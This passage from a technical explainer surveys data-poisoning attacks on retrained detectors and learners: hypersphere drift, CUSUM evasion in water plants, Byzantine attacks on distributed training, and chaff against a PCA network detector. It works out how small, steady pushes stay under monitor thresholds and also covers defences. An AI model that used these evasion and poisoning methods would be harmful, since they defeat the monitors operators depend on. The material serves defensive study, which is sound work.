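The second test concerned the share of the traffic an attacker would need. The 20 exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the sphere, so by the formula they required shares from 5.5% to 15.2%. Fifteen of them required at least 13%.

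Kloft and Laskov checked the two extremes by simulating attacks on an average-out detector:

| Exploit | Distance outside the sphere | Predicted share needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 radii | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 radii | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions are accurate for such a simple model. The paper concludes from a separate run that a false positive cap of 0.5% was practical on this traffic and would not disrupt normal operation.

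Supplying 15% of the requests to a busy website would be expensive and probably noticeable, but on a site with a few hundred visits a day it would take only a few dozen requests a day. All 20 exploits were so close to the sphere that the detector's memory hardly mattered. Even if the detector had unlimited memory and the attacker controlled all the new data, reaching the furthest exploit would take only about 10% more points than under average-out. The exponential bound is strong for targets several radii away, but this data set contained none.

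### Filters that the attacker cannot move

Unlike the sphere, the learners in two later papers have a filter that stays where it is.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) computes upper limits on the damage from an attacker who watches every update and adapts to it. One case is a running mean updated by the average-out formula, with optional random noise added as a defence. Here, though, the poison must stay within a fixed distance of the true mean and cannot follow the estimate as it moves.

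If that distance is $R$ and there is no added noise, the expected displacement levels off at $vR$ instead of $vR/(1-v)$. The fixed filter thus reduces the displacement by only 10% when the attacker's share is 10%, and by half when it is 50%. If the attacker supplies all the data, the fixed filter limits the displacement to $R$, while the moving sphere sets no limit. Bose and colleagues also computed limits for simple image classifiers with 1% to 5% poison, and none of the three kinds of attack they tried exceeded them.

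Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied a two-class classifier that updates its weights slightly after each example. An example pushes the weights in the direction of its input if its label is positive, and in the opposite direction if its label is negative. The attacker wants to move the weights to a chosen set of values, and can insert examples anywhere in the stream as long as they pass the filter.

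For each of four filters, Wang and colleagues worked out when a very simple attack succeeds quickly and when no attack can succeed, even with unlimited poison:

| Filter | What it accepts | Rapid poisoning is possible if | No attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | Inputs up to a certain length | Always | Never |
| Labelling oracle | The same inputs, but an annotator supplies the label | It accepts short inputs that push straight towards the target | All accepted examples lie in a convex region that misses the target direction |
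| Distance to centroid | Inputs close to the mean of their class | The accepted region for either class includes zero | Every accepted example pushes away from the target |
| Slab | Inputs close to the mean of their class, measured only along the line between the two class means | The accepted region for either class includes zero | Every accepted example pushes away from the target |

Zero matters because a region around it contains short inputs pointing in every direction, so the attacker can always find an acceptable example that pushes the weights the right way, even if only by a small step. Where rapid poisoning is possible, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, so halving the remaining distance to the target always takes about the same number of examples. In cases between the two extremes, an attack may or may not work.

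The last two filters use class means from clean data that the attacker cannot change. These means make complete protection possible, but a self-filtering detector lacks them. In experiments on four data sets, the slab filter was the strongest and the norm limit was the weakest. The slab filter could block every attack even when it kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

However, a strict filter also discards clean data. When 10% of the stream was poisoned, the classifier usually made the fewest errors with a filter that kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter filters slowed learning too much, and looser ones let the poison take effect faster. Discarding 10% to 30% of the clean data may be acceptable for training, but a detector that raised an alarm for each discarded example would be unusable. An operator who wants a filter this strict would need to set its threshold separately from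 the alarm threshold.

The difficulty of the task also matters, because clean data can correct a model only as fast as the model learns from them. Wang and colleagues constructed two extreme cases with a norm limit and one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. In the first, the input is a single number that reveals the answer, so each clean example gives the classifier everything it needs, and the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of clean examples. In the second, the input has 10,000 dimensions and each clean example gives information about only one of them, so the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

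### Long memory and honest drift

The same formulas describe how a detector adapts to a legitimate change in normal behaviour. Suppose one detector has kept a year of data, while another uses average-out with a memory of one week's data. If normal behaviour then shifts by an amount small enough that both still accept the new data, the average-out detector covers 90% of the shift in a little over two weeks. The other detector needs nine times as much new data as it already has, which takes nine years.

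The comparison reverses when an attacker controls all new data. Moving the centre by three radii then takes three weeks' worth of data for the short-memory detector and almost a thousand weeks' worth for the other. Neither detector can respond differently to the two situations, because the mean depends only on where the accepted points lie, not who sent them.

Kloft and Laskov suggest a large but limited memory as a compromise. Doubling $n$ halves the effect of each poisoned point but also doubles the time needed to follow a legitimate change in the data. If the attacker supplies a fixed share of the data, the limit on how far the detector can move, $v/(1-v)$ radii, does not depend on $n$. A longer memory then just delays the attack, which helps only if someone notices it in the meantime.

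More recent theory suggests that a better update rule cannot fully solve this problem. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study models that learn from a sequence of tasks, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous model. The strength of the penalty plays a similar role to the length of memory. If an attacker shifts the data in a constant share of the tasks, then for some problems no choice of penalty guarantees that the model's error will shrink to zero, even when each shift is limited in size. Because the poison looks like a legitimate change, a penalty strong enough to block it also prevents the model from learning what it should.

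This theorem allows a ceiling such as $v/(1-v)$, which limits the error without removing it. The theorem also applies only to frequent attacks. For an attacker who poisons only $K$ of $T$ tasks, Hu and Duan give a defence for linear models that compares consecutive updates and discards suspicious ones. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to $K^2/T$. In their image experiments, with 10 of 100 tasks poisoned, the defence detected every attack. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who adds poison in every period, as in Nelson's schedule.

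## Why per-period tests miss a small steady bias, and what memory adds

An attacker who adds poison in every period relies on ordinary variation to hide each addition. A per-period test uses only the current period's data and the current model, so it has little chance of detecting the poison. A test with memory does better because it adds up or compares evidence across periods, but a patient attacker can still get past it.

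### How a small bias adds up

Suppose an operator measures how far a detector's centre moves in one direction at each retraining. Clean data move it by a random amount, independent across periods, with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The attacker adds a steady push $d$ in that direction. A per-period test raises an alarm if a single move exceeds $3s$.

If $d = 0.5s$ and moves are normally distributed, a poisoned period has a 0.62% chance of triggering the alarm, compared with 0.135% for a clean one. Over 36 periods, the chance of at least one alarm is about 20%, compared with 5% without an attack. A single alarm in that time would hardly make anyone suspect poisoning.

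Now add up the moves. After $T$ periods the pushes come to $Td$. The honest moves partly cancel out, so their sum has a standard deviation of only $s\sqrt{T}$. A test that allows the sum three standard deviations reaches its threshold, on average, when

$$Td = 3s\sqrt{T} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \left(\frac{3s}{d}\right)^2$$

For $d = 0.5s$ this takes 36 periods. Even then the test has only a 50% chance of raising an alarm, since honest moves may offset the pushes. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 86 periods. Halving the push quadruples both times.

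With weekly retraining, 36 periods take more than eight months, and the attack may be over by then. An attacker who needs to move the centre by $6s$ at $0.5s$ a week finishes in 12 weeks, when the threshold for the sum is $10.4s$. An attacker who needs a total displacement $D$ will usually escape detection by taking more than $(D/3s)^2$ periods, which is only four for $D = 6s$. Going more slowly reduces the risk of detection further, because the total push stays the same while honest variation keeps accumulating. The test therefore works best against attacks that move quickly or need a large displacement.

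### The cumulative-sum test

A plain sum also has a practical problem, which is that someone has to decide when to start it. If it has been running for years before the attack, the honest moves from those years have already widened the threshold. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this by dropping old evidence whenever the evidence stops pointing to a problem. A common version goes like this:

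1. Predict the next measurement and take the absolute difference between prediction and observation, called the residual, $|r_t|$.
2. Subtract a fixed allowance $\delta$, which is slightly more than the average residual in normal operation.
3. Add the result to a running total $S_t$. If the total falls below zero, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then start again from zero.

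In one line:

$$S_{t+1} = \max\left(0,\; S_t + |r_t| - \delta\right)$$

With an allowance of 1 and a threshold of 3, residuals of 0.4, 1.6, 1.9, 0.7, 1.8 and 2.2 give running totals of 0, 0.6, 1.5, 1.2, 2.0 and 3.2. The sixth measurement triggers the alarm. A per-period test with the same threshold would not have raised an alarm for any of the six.

Without the allowance, ordinary noise would repeatedly push the total up until it caused a false alarm. But the allowance also leaves room for an attacker. An attacker who can set the measurements exactly can keep every residual at 1, and the total stays at zero. Noise that the attacker cannot control uses up part of the allowance, but a fairly large bias still fits. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average residual is 0.80, and a steady bias of 0.5 raises it only to 0.90. The bias has to reach about 0.73 before the total tends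 to climb.

Keeping separate totals for upward and downward deviations makes the test more sensitive, because honest deviations in opposite directions then cancel. But this version also needs an allowance, and any steady bias smaller than the allowance will trigger the test only by chance.

### How far stealthy attacks can push industrial systems

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compared this test with memoryless ones. The attacker falsifies sensor readings or commands in a plant and knows the detector's model, test and threshold, so can always stay just below the alarm level. Because the detection rate is then always zero, the paper instead measured how far the attacker can push the plant per unit of time, for a given average time between false alarms.

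Against a memoryless test, the best attack is a residual equal to the threshold at every step, which adds up to $N\tau$ after $N$ steps. Against CUSUM, the attacker can make one large deviation of $\tau + \delta$, which fills the running total to its limit. After that only $\delta$ per step is possible, for a sum of $\tau + N\delta$. A higher threshold therefore gives the attacker a single extra gain under CUSUM, but an extra gain at every step under the memoryless test. (The two thresholds are different numbers, because each test needs its own setting to reach a given rate of false alarms.)

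Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks, lasting 40 minutes on average, in a room-sized water treatment plant built for testing. The attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a water level that rose more slowly than the real one. The inlet closes when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1, so the attacker had to hide a difference of 0.3 metres. With a memoryless test, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. CUSUM prevented any spill at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

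CUSUM did less well at another stage of the plant, where the attacker wanted to lower the water's pH below 5, which is acidic enough to damage membranes and pipes. How long this took depended on how well the detector's model predicted the pH. The attacker needed less than three minutes against two of the models and more than five against the best one, but could succeed against any of them given enough time.

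Urbina and colleagues also used traffic recorded at a large US water utility and a simulated power grid. CUSUM again limited the attacker more than a memoryless test did at the same rate of false alarms, except over a range of very low thresholds in the grid simulation, where false alarms came every few seconds. Most of the earlier detectors they surveyed still used memoryless tests. Ghaeini, Tippenhauer and Zhou later pointed out in *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures* (2019) that an attacker who stays within the allowance does not need to know CUSUM's threshold. They proposed a detector that uses more features of the plant.

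None of these attacks poisons training data, but the arithmetic still applies to a retrained detector if each retraining counts as one step and the change in the model counts as the residual. An attacker can then move the model by up to $\tau$ per period if the defender checks each move separately, but eventually by only $\delta$ per period if the defender uses CUSUM. However, a retrained detector lacks two advantages of a physical plant. It learns what is normal from the data the attacker contaminates, whereas falsified data does not change the laws that govern a water tank. Weekly retraining also supplies only 52 measurements a year, while a plant supplies a new one every second or so.

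### Small biases in distributed learning

Researchers in distributed learning met the same problem in a setting where the attack does affect training. A server trains a model using many workers. In each round, every worker trains on its own share of the data and sends its parameters to the server, which combines them into the next round's starting model. Some workers may be malicious, or "Byzantine". The usual defence is to combine the parameters with a robust rule, such as a median, instead of averaging them.

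In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) noted that existing defences all judged each round separately. In their attack, the malicious workers all send the same parameters, shifted slightly from the honest mean but still within the honest workers' spread. With 24 malicious workers out of 50, the attacker can control the median if just two honest workers are further out in the same direction. If the honest values are normally distributed, a shift of up to 1.75 standard deviations should leave at least two further out. The attacker can estimate the mean and spread from the malicious workers' own data alone.

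They tested a shift of one standard deviation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 20% of workers malicious. Without an attack, the model classified 59.6% of test images correctly. The attack reduced this figure as follows:

| How the server combined the parameters | Relative fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Krum (adopts the one worker closest to its neighbours) | 66% |
| Bulyan (Krum followed by a trimmed mean) | 52% |
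| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Plain average | 28% |

The plain average did best because it diluted the shift to 0.2 standard deviations per round, whereas Krum could adopt the malicious parameters in full. A single huge value can still corrupt an average, but the result shows that a rule designed to stop large deviations can make small, steady ones worse.

Even smaller shifts were enough for a targeted attack. With 24% of workers malicious and shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations, a model that reads handwritten digits labeled a chosen image as the attacker wanted more than 95% of the time. Its accuracy on other images fell by less than one percentage point, so an operator who watched only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

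### What a rule without memory cannot do

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that the problem affects every memoryless rule. Their theorem covers any method whose result would be the same if someone shuffled the workers' names in each round. For any such method and any share $q$ of malicious workers, provided there are enough workers, there is a simple training problem on which the expected error always remains at least of the order of

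$$\frac{q\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest updates, and $\mu$ measures how strongly honest updates pull the model back towards the best solution. Under the theorem, the error for a given $\mu$ has a floor that further training cannot remove. That floor grows without limit only as $\mu$ approaches zero, so the result is weaker than the eventual "divergence" described in the paper's abstract. The floor has much the same cause as the ceiling on a centre's displacement, since in both cases a steady push meets a restoring pull.

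Shuffling the names matters because it hides each worker's history, which the server needs in order to decide which unusual updates to count. From a single round, it can't tell whether a few unusual updates come from attackers or from honest workers who happened to draw unusual data. Over many rounds it can, because attackers push in the same direction every time, while honest workers' updates are unusual only now and then and in varying directions.

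Memory therefore helps only if the attackers remain the same workers. If they can change identity from round to round, the theorem applies to every method, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance. Operators of an intrusion detector or a spam filter often cannot do this, because new senders are part of normal traffic and an attacker can easily pose as several senders.

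### Momentum and clipping

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose has two parts. First, each worker sends a running average of its updates, called momentum, instead of the latest update $g_i$ alone:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\, m_i$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this averages over roughly the last ten rounds. Averaging cuts the variance of the noise in an honest worker's updates to a tenth or less, but it preserves the attackers' bias, which always points the same way. A shift of one standard deviation in the original updates therefore becomes a shift of more than three in the averaged ones, which an ordinary robust rule can handle.

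The second part is a robust rule called centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result $v$ and moves it by the average of the workers' differences from it, after shortening any difference longer than a radius $c$:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v)\,\min\left(1,\frac{c}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

With clipping, no worker can move the result by more than $c/n$ per round, however extreme its message. Unlike a median, clipping still gives some weight to unusual honest workers. This made a large difference on a set of digits in which each class was half as common as the one before. Even without attackers, median-type rules got only 75% right, because they learned the two most common digits and treated the rest as outliers. Clipping did not have this problem.

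Karimireddy and colleagues prove that when momentum is combined with a suitable robust rule, the error measure shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. Their proof for clipping allows up to 10% of workers to be malicious. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 5 malicious workers out of 25, clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without an attack. Clipping without momentum lost a good deal of accuracy to the attack of Baruch and colleagues, so the memory in the workers' averages was essential.

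Attackers can use history too. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) designed an attack that exploits the previous round's momentum to get around centred clipping, then proposed a revised defence.

Recent work still uses momentum and tests it under harder conditions. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) adds a second layer of momentum and still tests against the 2019 attack. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) adapts the approach to a newer training algorithm. Its simulated attackers build their messages from the mean and spread of the honest workers' momentum, so averaging separates attackers from honest workers less easily.

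*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) considers rounds in which only some workers take part, so attackers can occasionally form a majority. In one attack, they use such a majority to send the model back towards its starting point. None of the robust rules tested could withstand this attack without additional clipping, which did not reduce accuracy.

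These results do not transfer directly to data poisoning, because a malicious worker can send any numbers, whereas a poisoner can influence a model only through its training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that arbitrary messages harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoning does. The error floor for memoryless rules may therefore overstate what a poisoner can achieve.

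### Shifting the mean or adding noise

Hu and Duan, whose theory of continual learning treats each period as a new task, come closer to the retrained detector. Their attacker has a budget $M$ for each poisoned task, which limits the average squared size of the changes to that task's data. The attacker can spend it on shifting the data in one direction or on random noise with mean zero. What a defender can achieve depends on this choice, on the budget, and on how many of the $T$ tasks the attacker poisons:

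| Tasks poisoned | Budget per task | Kind of poison | Can a defence guarantee that the error vanishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Shift | No |
| A constant share | Grows at least in proportion to $T$ | Shift or noise | No |
| A fixed number | Any size | Shift or noise | Yes |
| A constant share | Limited | Noise only | Yes |

In a one-number example from the proof, each task supplies one noisy observation of a true value $w^*$, which the model blends with its previous estimate. The attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every observation, an attack of size $M = \Delta^2$ per task. If the model blends in enough new data to correct its initial error, it ends up at $w^* + \Delta$. Otherwise, it keeps part of that error even without an attack.

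If the attacker uses the same budget for noise with variance $\Delta^2$, a model that averages all $T$ observations reduces the squared error from the noise to $\Delta^2/T$. After 100 tasks, this is a hundredth of the squared error that the shift would have left, so a patient attacker does better with a shift.

This ranking holds for a model that estimates a value or a relationship. Many anomaly detectors also estimate how widely normal data vary, and extra variance causes a lasting bias in that estimate. The chaff against the PCA detector works this way, and the poison in the worked example mostly does too. An attacker can therefore raise a threshold permanently without changing the mean.

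When attacks are rare, a large update may mean that the current task is poisoned, or that a clean task is correcting a model that earlier poison had displaced. Hu and Duan's defence therefore computes a score that combines the last two updates so that the effect of everything before them cancels, leaving only the disagreement between the last two tasks. If that disagreement is too large, the defence discards both tasks and returns to the model from before them. In the image experiments, the score sometimes revealed attacks during which test accuracy barely changed.

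The same design makes the defence unsuitable for detecting gradual poisoning. Two neighbouring tasks with the same shift match each other, so the score stays low. If the shift grows slowly, they differ only by the latest increase. The experiments also set the alarm level at a multiple of the average recent score, so an attacker who raised the scores slowly could raise that level too.

### Limiting the attacker's time

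Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit how long an attack lasts instead of how much data it poisons. They use two measures, earliness (how long before the latest data the attack began) and duration (the time from the first poisoned record to the last). An attacker may be able to create any number of records but usually cannot backdate them if the operator records when each one arrives.

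Their defence trains a separate model on each period's data and lets the latest $k$ models vote. Suppose 24 monthly models all agree on an answer. An attack that began in the last 11 months can change at most 11 votes, however much data it poisons, so the original answer still wins by 13 to 11. Real models agree less often, which leaves a smaller margin. If each model trains on $n$ months of data instead of one, an attack that lasts $\tau$ months can affect up to $\tau + n - 1$ models instead of $\tau$, which weakens the protection.

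Wang and Feizi tested this by having models sort 191,939 HuffPost headlines, published over 71 months, into 41 categories. Using a vote among 24 models, each trained on a single month, they could prove for a sizeable share of the headlines that no attack starting within the last 8 to 11 months could change the answer. They could prove the same for attacks at any time that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. The vote reduced accuracy only slightly. It also needs hardly any extra training, since the operator keeps the old models and trains one new model per month as before.

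Voting exploits the main weakness of gradual poisoning, which is that it takes time. The four-period attack in the worked example could corrupt only 4 of 24 detectors. But the proof assumes that poison affects only models trained on data from the time of the attack. Self-filtering breaks this assumption because a poisoned detector selects the training data for the next one, so the damage can outlast the attack. To keep the guarantee, the operator would have to train each model on unfiltered data or use a filter that does not depend on earlier poisoned models.

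A long vote also slows the response to legitimate changes in the data. If a new kind of normal data appears, 13 of the 24 models may have to learn it before the majority accepts it, which takes over a year with monthly models. The vote also does not protect against an attacker who keeps poisoning the data for longer than that.

### Last period's model or a fixed reference

A simpler form of memory is to keep a trusted early model, or the clean data behind it, and compare each new model with that. Comparing the new model only with last period's model shows the latest push, $d$. Comparing it with the fixed reference shows the whole displacement, $Td$, which is the sum of all the moves since the reference. How useful this is depends on what honest data do in the meantime. For a push of half a standard deviation per period, there are three cases:

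| Honest data | New model against last period's | New model against a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same, apart from measurement error | Push remains hidden in noise | Displacement reaches 3 standard deviations after 6 periods |
| Wander at random | Push remains hidden in noise | Displacement reaches 3 standard deviations after 36 periods |
| Drift steadily in the attacker's direction | Push looks like drift | Displacement looks like drift |

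In the first case, each period's position has its own measurement error, so the errors do not build up and the displacement only has to exceed three times a single error. In the second case, honest moves accumulate as well, so the operator has to widen the threshold with $\sqrt{T}$, as in the calculation above. If the operator leaves it at $3s$, honest moves alone will put the model outside it, in either direction, 32% of the time after 9 periods and 62% of the time after 36.

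The headlines show how quickly and unevenly honest data can change. Wang and Feizi's classifier recognised 59.0% of world news headlines when it trained on the latest month, but only 25.6% when it trained on the latest twelve, which included that month. For travel headlines, the longer record raised accuracy from 52.3% to 62.3%. A year-old reference may therefore be useful for one part of the data and badly out of date for another. An operator can replace the reference from time to time, but needs to check the new one independently. Otherwise, replacing it is the same as retraining at longer intervals, which an attacker can also poison.

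Steady drift is the hardest case, and collecting more data does not help. In Hu and Duan's example, observations of a true value $w^*$ to which an attacker always adds $\Delta$ have exactly the same distribution as clean observations of a true value $w^* + \Delta$. Any test that uses only these observations, however long its memory, must therefore raise alarms equally often in both cases. The same is true of a slow increase in traffic, which might come from new customers or from chaff that an attacker has made to look like them.

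To separate the two, an operator needs information from outside the contaminated data, such as a list of new customers or a sample of records inspected by hand. A second signal that the attacker does not control can also help. At the US water utility, Urbina and colleagues found pairs of sensor signals that normally moved almost exactly together. When they used one signal to help predict the other, an attacker who had compromised only one of them could not push it as far without raising an alarm. But they note that an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can report exactly what the model predicts while driving the plant into an unsafe state.

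## The network-traffic experiment: four growth schedules

In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues tested gradual poisoning on the weekly network detector, increasing it by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. They first ran single-period attacks on real traffic records, then simulated the gradual ones.

### How the detector models normal traffic

The traffic came from Abilene, a backbone network for US research institutions with 12 sites and 15 two-way connections between them. A flow is all the traffic that enters at one given site and leaves at another, or at the same one, so there were 144 flows. The detector receives only the total volume on each of 54 links, which are the two directions of every connection plus an entry link and an exit link at every site. A flow crosses 4.5 links on average and shares them with other flows, so a flood may not stand out in the total for any one link.

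Each five-minute measurement is a list of 54 volumes, or a point in 54-dimensional space. Training on a week of these points takes four steps:

1. Subtract the mean of all the points, $\hat c$.
2. Find the direction along which the points vary most. This is the first principal component.
3. Remove the variation along that direction, find the direction in which the rest varies most, and repeat until there are four directions.
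4. Set a threshold based on the variation that the four directions leave unexplained.

A new measurement $x$ raises an alarm if

$$\lVert (I-VV^{\top})(x-\hat c)\rVert^2 > Q$$

The columns of $V$ are the four normal directions, so $VV^{\top}(x-\hat c)$ is the part of the centered measurement that lies along them, and the left side is the squared length of the remainder. This squared length should exceed the threshold $Q$ for only a small, chosen share of normal measurements, assuming the remainders follow a Gaussian distribution.

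Four directions are enough because a few very large flows, which Huang and colleagues call "elephant" flows, carry most of the traffic. The many "mouse" flows are usually nearly empty, with occasional spikes.

Nelson measured how fast the remainder grows as traffic is added to a flow. On clean data, the remainder grew by a median of at least one unit per unit of added traffic for 99% of flows, so a flood would show up clearly. The main exceptions were the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which were so close to the normal directions that an attacker could flood them without any poisoning. To flood almost any other flow undetected, the attacker first has to change the directions.

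### How chaff turns the normal directions

*Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) points out that the detector assumes nobody has tampered with its training data. An attacker can exploit this by adding chaff, which makes the traffic on one route vary enough to pull one of the directions the detector treats as normal towards that route.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the detector watches only two volumes, A on a busy route and B on the route the attacker plans to flood. A has a variance of 9 and B a variance of 2. Their covariance is 2, because both rise and fall with the time of day. The detector uses a single normal direction and sets its threshold at three standard deviations of the remainder. The planned flood would add 10 to B. Beforehand, the attacker adds chaff to B at random moments, which increases the variance of B but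 not its covariance with A:

| Variance of the chaff | Angle between the normal direction and A | Remainder from the flood | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15° | 9.7 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 38° | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 63° | 4.5 | 8.5 |

The chaff helps the attacker by turning the normal direction towards B, which then explains more of the flood, and by adding unexplained variation, which raises the threshold. The detector still barely catches the flood at a variance of 6, but misses it by a wide margin at 10.

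Rubinstein and colleagues plotted the same effect on the Abilene data. Adding heavy chaff to one flow, which they report as 35% poisoning, turned the first principal component sharply towards that flow.

Rubinstein and colleagues found in 2008 that increasing the number of normal directions did not protect against the attack, probably because one of the extra directions can align with the chaff.

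### Three ways to add chaff

The three levels of knowledge in the threat model lead to different ways of choosing when to add chaff.

The uninformed attacker decides at random in each five-minute interval whether to add a fixed amount $\theta$ or nothing.

The locally informed attacker compares the current volume $y_t$ on the entry link with a level $\alpha$, usually the average, and adds

$$c_t = \left(\max\{0,\; y_t-\alpha\}\right)^{\theta}$$

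The attacker adds chaff only when traffic is above the average. The amount increases with the excess, and $\theta$ now controls how steeply. For example, if $\theta$ is 0.5, the attacker adds 10 units of chaff for an excess of 100 units and 20 for an excess of 400. The paper calls this method Add-More-If-Bigger.

Timing matters because of how variances add up. If $x$ is the ordinary traffic and $c$ the chaff, then

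$$\mathrm{Var}(x+c)=\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(c)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,c)$$

The last term is about zero for random chaff. It is positive when chaff arrives while the link is already busy, so the same kind of variation in the chaff produces more variation in the total.

The globally informed attacker looks for the chaff, on any flow, that lets the largest possible flood pass, given a limit on the total chaff. Rubinstein and colleagues could not solve this problem exactly, so they solved an easier version that assumes clean traffic varies equally in every normal direction and not at all in the others. Real traffic does not vary this way, so their globally informed attack may not be the strongest one possible.

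In the solution, the attacker puts all the chaff on the flow it intends to flood. This works better than adding chaff to an elephant flow, which already dominates the normal directions, and then flooding a different flow that shares some of its links. A locally informed attacker already puts all its chaff on the target flow, so global knowledge helps only in choosing when to add chaff and how much.

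### Results for a single poisoned week

For the single-period attacks, Rubinstein and colleagues trained the detector on one poisoned week of Abilene traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next. They picked the two weeks, out of 24, on which the detector missed the fewest attacks, so the starting point favoured the detector.

To simulate a flood, the researchers replaced a flow's volume in one five-minute interval with a fixed large value, 1.5 times a cutoff from earlier research. They repeated this for each of the 144 flows in each of the 2,016 intervals, which gave 290,304 test attacks for each poisoned training set.

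The false negative rate was 3.67% on clean data. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the rate rose to 28% for the locally informed attacker and 38% for the globally informed one. The uninformed attacker gained the least. With 30% extra traffic, the rate for the globally informed attacker reached about 90%, but the paper notes that so much chaff would probably reveal the poisoning.

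The group's other accounts all report a large increase from 10% extra traffic (chaff), though their figures differ slightly. Rubinstein and colleagues reported a sixfold rise in 2008, from 4% to 24%. Rubinstein calls the increase sevenfold in *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, and the 2009 paper puts it at nearly eightfold.

The paper points out that an attacker with a 28% success rate can try again in another interval. If attempts were independent, five of them would give an 81% chance of at least one success. This probably overstates the attacker's chances, because 28% is an average over all flows, and some may be easy to flood while others are nearly impossible. Every failed attempt also raises an alarm.

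An operator cannot repair the poisoned detector by adjusting its threshold. Rubinstein and colleagues compared how many attacks and how many harmless events the detector flagged at every possible threshold. With 20% extra traffic from the locally informed attacker, its performance was on average close to raising alarms at random. At the detector's own threshold, detections and false alarms both fell quickly as the chaff increased. As in the worked example, the drop in false alarms may look like an improvement.

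The false alarm figures are less certain than the others because nobody had labelled the real traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues treated a measurement as harmless if it was close to a smoothed trend of its flow. This leaves out unusual but harmless traffic, so the detector would probably raise more false alarms in practice.

### The gradual attack

The gradual attack needed many consecutive weeks of data, and the real records turned out to be unsuitable. Traffic on Abilene changed so much over the six months that the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without poisoning. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore generated artificial weeks from a model fitted to one real week:

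1. For each flow, they fitted a sum of regular waves, with periods from 1.5 hours to 7 days, to capture daily and weekly cycles.
2. They looked at how far the real traffic departed from these waves. The largest shortfall, $m$, served as the limit for ordinary variation, and they treated anything more than $m$ above the waves as an anomaly.
3. To produce new traffic, they added normally distributed noise to the waves, with larger bursts at random moments to imitate harmless anomalies.

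They also limited every link to its real capacity, which was 10 gigabits per second for all but one, and cut off any chaff that would have exceeded it. The simulated traffic was stationary, meaning its cycles and typical variation stayed the same from week to week.

After one clean week, the attack ran through the usual weekly cycle of self-filtering and retraining. The attacker used the locally informed method, according to Huang and colleagues, and adjusted $\theta$ each week to reach the planned volume. The experiment measured the false negative rate after each round:

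| Growth per week | False negative rate | Share of the chaff rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rises slowly over many weeks | About 5% throughout |
| 2% | Over 50% by the tenth week | About 5% throughout |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | About 5% throughout |
| 15% | Over 70% after three weeks | High at first, about 5% after a month |

On the three slower schedules, self-filtering was almost useless. About 95% of each week's chaff entered the training data, and the rejection rate did not increase as the chaff accumulated.

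The 15% schedule had a more surprising result. The filter noticed and rejected some of this chaff in the first weeks, yet the attacker still got past the detector more than 70% of the time after three weeks. In the worked example, too fast a schedule failed completely because all the poison had the same score. Here the amount of chaff varied from interval to interval, so the filter probably removed the most extreme intervals but left many others containing chaff, which changed the next model. After about a month the detector was so badly poisoned that its rejection rate fell to the level seen with the slower schedules. A robust version of the detector rejected more of the chaff and resisted the attack much better.

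Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that growth of 2% to 5% a week can do serious damage without the detector noticing.

### What grows by 5% a week

It is unclear which quantity these growth rates apply to. In Nelson's formula, $A_t=\kappa A_{t-1}$, the rate applies to the chaff. But when the 2009 paper presents its results, it describes a schedule that increases the attacked links' average traffic "by a factor of g from week to week", and Nelson describes the results the same way.

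The two versions lead to very different attacks. If the chaff grew by 5% a week, the third week would have only about 10% more chaff than the first, so the outcome would depend mainly on the starting amount, which neither account gives. If the total traffic grew by 5% a week, the schedule would determine the amount of chaff in every week. The calculations below use this second reading because it fits the description of the results better.

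On this reading, traffic on the attacked links is 5% above its clean level in the first poisoned week, 10.25% in the second and 15.8% in the third, so the chaff more than triples in two weeks.

### How much the attacker saves

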